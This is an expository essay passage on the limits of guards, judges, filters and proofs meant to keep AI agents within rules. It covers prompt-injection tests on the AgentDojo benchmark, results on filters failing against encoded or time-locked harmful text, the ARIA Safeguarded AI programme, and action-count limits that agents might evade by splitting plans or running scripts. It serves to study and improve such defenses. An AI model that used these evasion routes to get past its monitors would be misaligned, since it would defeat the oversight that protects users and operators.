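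The question is decidable for many practical rules. One example is a limit of $500 per recipient per day, counted in whole dollars. The total only goes up, and the rule compares it only with a fixed number. Once the total passes 500, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis needs to distinguish only 502 cases: the totals from 0 to 500, and anything higher. It can also consider a single recipient, because each recipient has a separate total. Quotas work the same way, and "send nothing after the user revokes access" needs only a yes-or-no entry. The analysis may still take a long time, but its memory use grows only moderately with the size of the rules.

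Comparing two counters with each other can make the question undecidable again, even if both only go up. Their difference can go up and down, so such differences can serve as the counters in the simulation.

### When only a judge can tell

No database records whether an email contains personal data, so a guard enforcing a rule about personal data needs a *judge*, usually a language model, to give each proposed action a risk score. The guard blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. Its *miss rate* is the share of violations it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of compliant actions it blocks.

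Suppose a judge gives the following scores:

| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

A guard that blocks only high scores misses 20 percent of violations and blocks 5 percent of harmless emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5 percent of violations and blocks 30 percent of harmless emails. It has to block every email to catch every violation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other way of using these scores gives fewer false blocks at the same miss rates. The chance of at least one miss grows over a long task, as it does with a classifier's errors.

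More information can improve the trade-off. In one test, *What Can Be Enforced?* used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the other from untrusted text. A judge that sees only the calls cannot tell them apart. When given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs, while a model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

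### The test of 23 judges

In a larger test, 23 judges scored 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. When every attacker's goal was compared with every user request, the attacker's goal had the higher score in 66 to 86 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and counting ties as half. Larger models were not consistently better judges. The judges saw only the instruction, without its source, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context.

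The study then used conformal prediction to choose each judge's threshold so that the guard would miss at most a given share of violations. With a target of 5 percent, the guard blocked everything at all 23 thresholds.

This result reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges. Each calibration used half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 violations, and a 5 percent target requires at least 19. With fewer, the guard has to block everything, even with an excellent judge, just as a predicted set has to include every state when there are too few calibration images.

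With a target of missing at most 10 percent of violations, the threshold was the lowest score among the calibration violations. The guard based on Gemma-2-9B then missed 1 percent of violations and blocked 78 percent of harmless requests. With a target of 20 percent, it missed about 14 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 26 percent, so the test doesn't confirm that the guard met the target.

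### Why offline scores don't predict live results

The study also ran guards with a live agent, which worked through 949 episodes in which attackers had hidden instructions in the data it read. Two guards used different judges and thresholds:

| | No guard | Guard with a 3B judge | Guard with a 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
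| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The first guard prevented most attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. In the 560 episodes with office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard. The strict guard still blocked 85 percent of the calls there, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The second guard reduced attacks from 45 to 30, but this could be due to chance.

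Gemma-2-9B was among the better judges offline, but in live runs none of the three thresholds tested reduced successful attacks significantly. At the strictest threshold, it blocked 35 percent of calls in the banking tasks, and successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144.

Offline scores are a poor guide to how well a guard will work, because the guard changes what the agent does next. In a repetition with 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict guard, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter guard, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves the point with two imaginary agents that behave identically without a guard and get identical scores from the judge. After a refusal, one gives up and the other proposes a new violation. Data from unguarded runs can't distinguish them, so designers have to test the guard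 and the agent together. Error rates from ordinary data also stop applying if someone words a text to mislead the judge.

Enforcing a poor judgement can be worse than enforcing nothing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a gate that enforced an airline's policy raised a large model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text when an action was due, a smaller model did worse with a gate that enforced such judgements than with the conversation alone.

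### Can a filter judge programs by what they do?

Some researchers argue that filtering text by its meaning is impossible in principle. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish *syntactic* rules, such as "contains no word from this list", from *semantic* rules, such as "gives no instructions for a crime". Their first argument concerns programs written by a language model, and it has three premises:

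1. The rule judges a program by its behaviour, and some programs comply while others don't.
2. Programs can have any length and use unlimited memory.
3. The filter must give the right verdict on every program.

Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would do harm. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and then delete the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation ends, so a filter that was always right about such programs would solve the halting problem.

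*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this to all rules about text. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If no such algorithm exists, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because a programmer could fix finitely many with a list of corrections and so produce the missing algorithm. In that case, a guard that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

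Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real outputs and computers, because they are finite. A table could list the right verdict for every output up to a given length, but it would be far too large to build. Glukhov and colleagues add that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

Even if a filter makes infinitely many errors, they can be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate, so a filter can still be accurate in ordinary use.

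A designer can also give up the third premise and block every program that the filter can't verify. This is sound, but Amer and colleagues caution that it may block a warning or remedy that somebody needs.

The most useful reply is to check actions instead of programs. A monitor that intercepts every action of a running program can stop the deletion when the program attempts it, without having to predict whether the calculation will end. Guards on tool calls have this advantage over filters on text.

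### What if the text is in code?

The second argument by Glukhov and colleagues also applies to texts of limited length. It has different premises:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes.
2. A forbidden text stays forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it.
3. The filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows.

Under some code, any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one. The filter therefore has to forbid everything or nothing.

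The argument's weak point is its inference that a filter must treat a text as forbidden because the recipient might know such a code. By that standard, a human censor couldn't approve even a weather report. In practice a filter can accept some risk, and it may be able to read the conversation in which the user describes the code. Glukhov and colleagues note that their theorem covers only output filtering, but they argue that recognising such instructions in general runs into the problem raised in the first argument.

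The argument doesn't apply to a system that can send only answers from an approved list, because such a system can't produce arbitrary codes, but it is also much less useful. A user may still be able to combine approved answers into something harmful. To prevent this, the guard's state would have to include the answers the user has already received, perhaps in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, rather than expecting a perfect filter.

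### Filters with limited computing power

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a filter can work within a realistic amount of time, even if a perfect but slow one exists. For filters on prompts, they prove that some models have harmful prompts that the filter can't tell apart from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's weights, and must let ordinary prompts through. It also assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are messages that nobody can open without a certain amount of computation.

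The result for output filters holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm is very hard to assess, for instance because it appears only in the long-term consequences of a business plan. A malicious model could then give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

Both theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any model in use is one. For the first theorem, Ball and colleagues construct a model that opens the puzzles and follows the instructions inside. They consider the difference in computing power between filter and model realistic, because companies use small models as filters to save time and money. That premise fails if a company gives the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that outside filters aren't enough and that auditors should have access to a model's weights.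 The second theorem does not apply where harm is easy to recognise, as when a guard checks a refund against the shop's records.

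## Can such guarantees cover open-ended real-world harm?

A guard needs a few facts from a shop's database to check a refund. Some researchers want equally firm guarantees for much broader rules, such as "this system will never help anyone start an epidemic". Such harm may come months after the output, through other people's actions, and in ways nobody has listed in advance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

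*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a guarantee might work. Like the cart's proof, it would combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but each would have to do much more. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If neither proof is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of this limit that converges with more computing time.

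A *gatekeeper* is a guard that releases an output only if it comes with such a proof or risk limit. Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow:

1. The system submits a schedule and a proof that the schedule is safe.
2. The proof refers to a world model, which gives a range for tomorrow's demand and a probability for each kind of breakdown.
3. It also refers to a specification, which requires the chance of a blackout to be below one in 10,000.
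4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the gatekeeper releases the schedule. Otherwise the grid's operators use a conventional schedule as the fallback.

Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, because the proof is about the schedule. This avoids the obstacles to proofs about large networks.

### Provable limits on dangerous hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building checks into the equipment that an AI system needs to do harm. In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Each stage depends on a machine, which would work only if given a proof that the job meets its rules. The chips in data centres would run only certified programs, DNA synthesis machines would make only sequences with a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one.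 Tegmark and Omohundro would apply these checks first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in the formal language Metamath, even one that was extremely hard to find. Even a system far more intelligent than humans can't make a false theorem pass a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to remain too messy for proofs, so they want AI to turn what the networks have learned into ordinary programs that come with their own proofs. Humans would still choose the specifications, with help from AI.

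They call this the only path to guaranteed control. They are right that tests can't rule out every attack, but a proof rules out only the attacks that can be expressed in its model.

### What has ARIA's programme changed?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to put these ideas into practice. Its overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million for the programme of the same name. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 proposal, launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It was meant to show gatekeepers working in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

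Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would no longer fund a dedicated team to train AI for this work, because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

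ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems. These projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than general-purpose chat, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA says progress in AI has disproved this assumption. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can get an equally capable model without one.

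In May 2026, Ammann, the new programme director, wrote in the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first target is cybersecurity. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent team then spends a week trying to break it, and reviewing the results takes another week. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

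The programme has also funded mathematical research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen projects, some of which have ended, on languages for describing world models, specifications and proofs. The team on a project about the supply of medicines has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply chain, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. The general toolkit is still being built, and the call scheduled the cybersecurity projects to run as late as November 2027.

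ARIA attributed the changes to the pace of AI and the state of international politics, so they aren't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. But they leave the original claim largely untested. The argument for that claim depends on people being able to specify harm, model the world well enough, find the proofs, and prevent anyone from bypassing the verified part.

### Can anyone specify harm?

A DNA synthesis machine could have either of these specifications:

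- It never makes a sequence that matches an entry on a list of dangerous organisms.
- It never makes a sequence that could seriously harm people.

Engineers could prove the first one without any biology, since it concerns only the machine's orders and the list. However, it allows a new virus that is not on the list. It may also allow a customer to order a listed virus in short pieces and join them later. The machine can guard against this by including the customer's earlier orders in its state, but that state will lack orders placed with other companies unless those companies share their records.

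The second specification covers all these cases, but nobody can yet write it in a form that a program can check. Theoretical definitions of harm exist, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, and build on formal accounts of causation. To apply one to a virus, the verifier would have to work out what the virus does to people, which turns the specification problem into a modelling problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in plain language, much like the language-model judges in the previous section. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties, as they do for tool calls. A level 7 specification would capture everything humans might want in every context. Most of the systems with proofs described so far have level 3 specifications.

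Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. They also consider a rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this rule would require less knowledge of the world, but it would require identifying beliefs inside a language model, and existing proofs cover only small parts of such models.

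Another option, described by Ammann, is to limit how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Deaths that would have happened anyway would then not count against a medical planning system. The designer still has to specify which outcomes are harmful. The comparison also treats inaction as safe, so a system that withholds an urgent warning could meet the specification.

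Designers can require a system to satisfy several specifications at once. This helps if one of them covers a harm that the others miss, but not if nobody thought of the harm.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. A few equations describe a cart or a car well enough, but there is no complete set of rules for biology or society. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells that are more complex. Predicting what a new virus will do this way would require simulating whole bodies over months or years. Someone modeling misinformation would not even know whose minds to include, because anyone might pass a message on.

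Even a perfect set of rules would need data about the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google and Harvard published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty.

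This objection is strong against exact prediction, which a guard doesn't need. The cart's guard works without a wind forecast if it has an upper limit on the wind's strength. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. An accurate model of it would itself amount to a human-level AI, so they propose listing a range of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for each.

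A guarantee can account for what people do if the range of their possible actions is narrow. Road users can't exceed certain speeds, so a car can leave enough room for whatever they do. The reader of a chatbot's answer can do far more. If the model of the reader includes every possible reaction, almost any answer could be misused, and the gatekeeper has to block nearly everything. If the designer excludes unlikely reactions, the guarantee no longer covers them.

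The uncertainty can also become part of the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

To guarantee 99 percent over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000.

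A number this small is hard to justify. By the 3/*p* rule for test driving, supporting it with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 steps without a modelling error, and someone would have to notice any error that occurred. The test conditions would also have to match those of later use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent. Nobody can count how often a model fails in situations that have never occurred, so experts have to estimate ε, and the guarantee is only as reliable as their estimate.

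Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably, and they reason that a world predictable enough for such plans can also be modelled well. But an attacker and a verifier need different knowledge. The attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, for instance by testing several versions of a virus, whereas the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan before it begins.

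Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since other people can then criticise it. Writing the model down doesn't make its assumptions true, though, and a narrow rule needs fewer assumptions than a broad one. For the DNA machine, the list of dangerous organisms requires almost no assumptions about the human body.

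Engineers already rely on narrow rules to make dangerous things safe. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers design bridges using tested equations, tables of materials and safety margins rather than simulating every atom, and a program could check that a design produced by an AI system follows the same rules.

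These rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule but fails in a way they don't cover. A capable AI system with the wrong goal could search for such designs much more thoroughly than a person could. Existing rules are therefore a good basis for guarantees against mistakes, but a weaker basis for guarantees against sabotage.

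A model monitor like the one for cars could trigger a fallback when the world stops matching the model, and Ammann includes such monitoring in the programme's plans. This is useful for a power grid, where operators can often intervene before a fault spreads, but of little use after someone has released a virus.

### What do AI-written proofs change?

Until recently, the labour that proofs required was itself a strong objection. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, as ARIA notes in its call. That is about 340 lines per person per year. So much work was impractical for most software, though it was worthwhile for a few critical components. In HACMS, a US military research programme, vehicles with verified software, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

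AI has made proofs much easier to find. In one set of tests from 2025, language models wrote programs with correct proofs for 82 percent of the specifications in the language Dafny and 27 percent of those in Lean. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software had confirmed several of the proofs. The third premise is therefore much more plausible than it was in 2024, at least for software designed to be verified. Proofs about large neural networks face the separate obstacles described earlier.

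The mathematical results give little evidence about the first two premises. Mathematicians have examined the exact statement of a famous conjecture for years, so the only open question is whether it is true, whereas "this sequence is harmless to people" has never been stated exactly. The Dafny and Lean tests also supplied the specifications, so the models only had to meet them. ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of possible attacks may leave out real ones, so it pays a separate team to attack the verified software.

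AI can also help write specifications and world models, for example by suggesting cases that the designers forgot. But Ammann says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review with particular care. A stronger search also makes a flawed specification more dangerous, because it will find more plans that satisfy the specification's wording but defeat its purpose.

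### Can people get around the verified part?

A proof about a DNA machine gives no protection if the laboratory can use an older machine that lacks the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global standard that all powerful hardware must meet. Such a standard is easier to enforce where few companies make the equipment. It would also have to deal with machines already in use, and a single manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard could undo much of the benefit.

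The proof must also describe the actual machine in the laboratory. A buyer can check the mathematics but can't easily tell whether the circuits match the proof or whether someone has altered them. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. Users of an online AI service never see the machine. Inspections and secure chips can help, but then the guarantee also depends on the inspectors and the chip makers.

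Even in cybersecurity, where the verified object is a program, many attacks bypass the program. ARIA estimates that attacks on the behaviour of software and hardware alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves routes that even perfectly verified software would leave open, such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers.

Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that no missile could launch without the code might have been correct, but relying on it to prevent unauthorised launches would have meant assuming that the code was hard to guess.

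### Limits that ignore the state

If nobody can define or observe the relevant state, a limit could do without it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes this for AI agents that might cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a full list of what could trigger one, so designers can't choose the right features of the environment to monitor. They do choose the agent's possible actions, however, and a program can record each action. The proposal works as follows:

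1. The designer removes actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action must be harmless on its own under normal conditions.
2. The designer decides which actions count towards the limit. These might be the ones that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but not the agent's internal reasoning.
3. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions in a row. It then has to stop or consult a person.

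Developers would submit the list of actions, the limit and the evidence to a regulator. Osogami compares this with rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which also allow a small step beyond what experience has shown to be safe. Those rules miss agents that gain much of their ability from computation after training, whereas a limit on actions applies however the agent was built.

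A guard needs little more than a counter to enforce a limit such as "no more than 50 actions without approval". It doesn't rely on a sensor that could misread the state or a world model that could leave something out. The limit is also a safety property, so a monitor that controls every action can enforce it with certainty.

That certainty covers the number of actions, not the harm they may cause. The claim that 50 actions are safe rests on experience with 49. The cart shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it always starts from a standstill with six free cells ahead. If it speeds up at every step, it moves one cell, then two, then three. No sequence of three steps makes it fall, so a tester who counts only falls would approve a fourth. But after the third step the cart may be at the edge with a speed of 3, and it then falls whatever a human supervisor does. The safe limit is two steps, and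 the tester needs the distance, the speed and a model of the brakes to find it.

Limiting the number of actions also limits harm only roughly. An agent can copy a confidential file and upload it in two actions, while an agent that sorts 10,000 photographs may be harmless throughout. Osogami acknowledges that length doesn't measure risk directly and argues only that longer sequences give an agent more ways to do harm. The limit's effect also depends on how actions are counted. If starting a script counts as one action, the script can do thousands of things within the limit.

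Several agents can divide a long plan among themselves. Osogami would count their actions together if they cooperate openly, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. Another open question is how to make an agent stop reliably. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit. An outside counter would be safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Osogami concedes that malicious developers could evade the rule, and relies on legal penalties to deter them.

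At every stop, the person who approves the next 50 actions also has to judge whether they are safe in the current state, which is the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid. With a limit of 50, a task of 10,000 actions needs about 200 approvals, and a tired reviewer may start to approve everything. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomous agents.

Designers can combine two kinds of limit in one system. The guard can apply exact rules to payments and file access, where records show the state. For actions whose consequences nobody can model, it can limit how many the agent takes before a person looks at the result.
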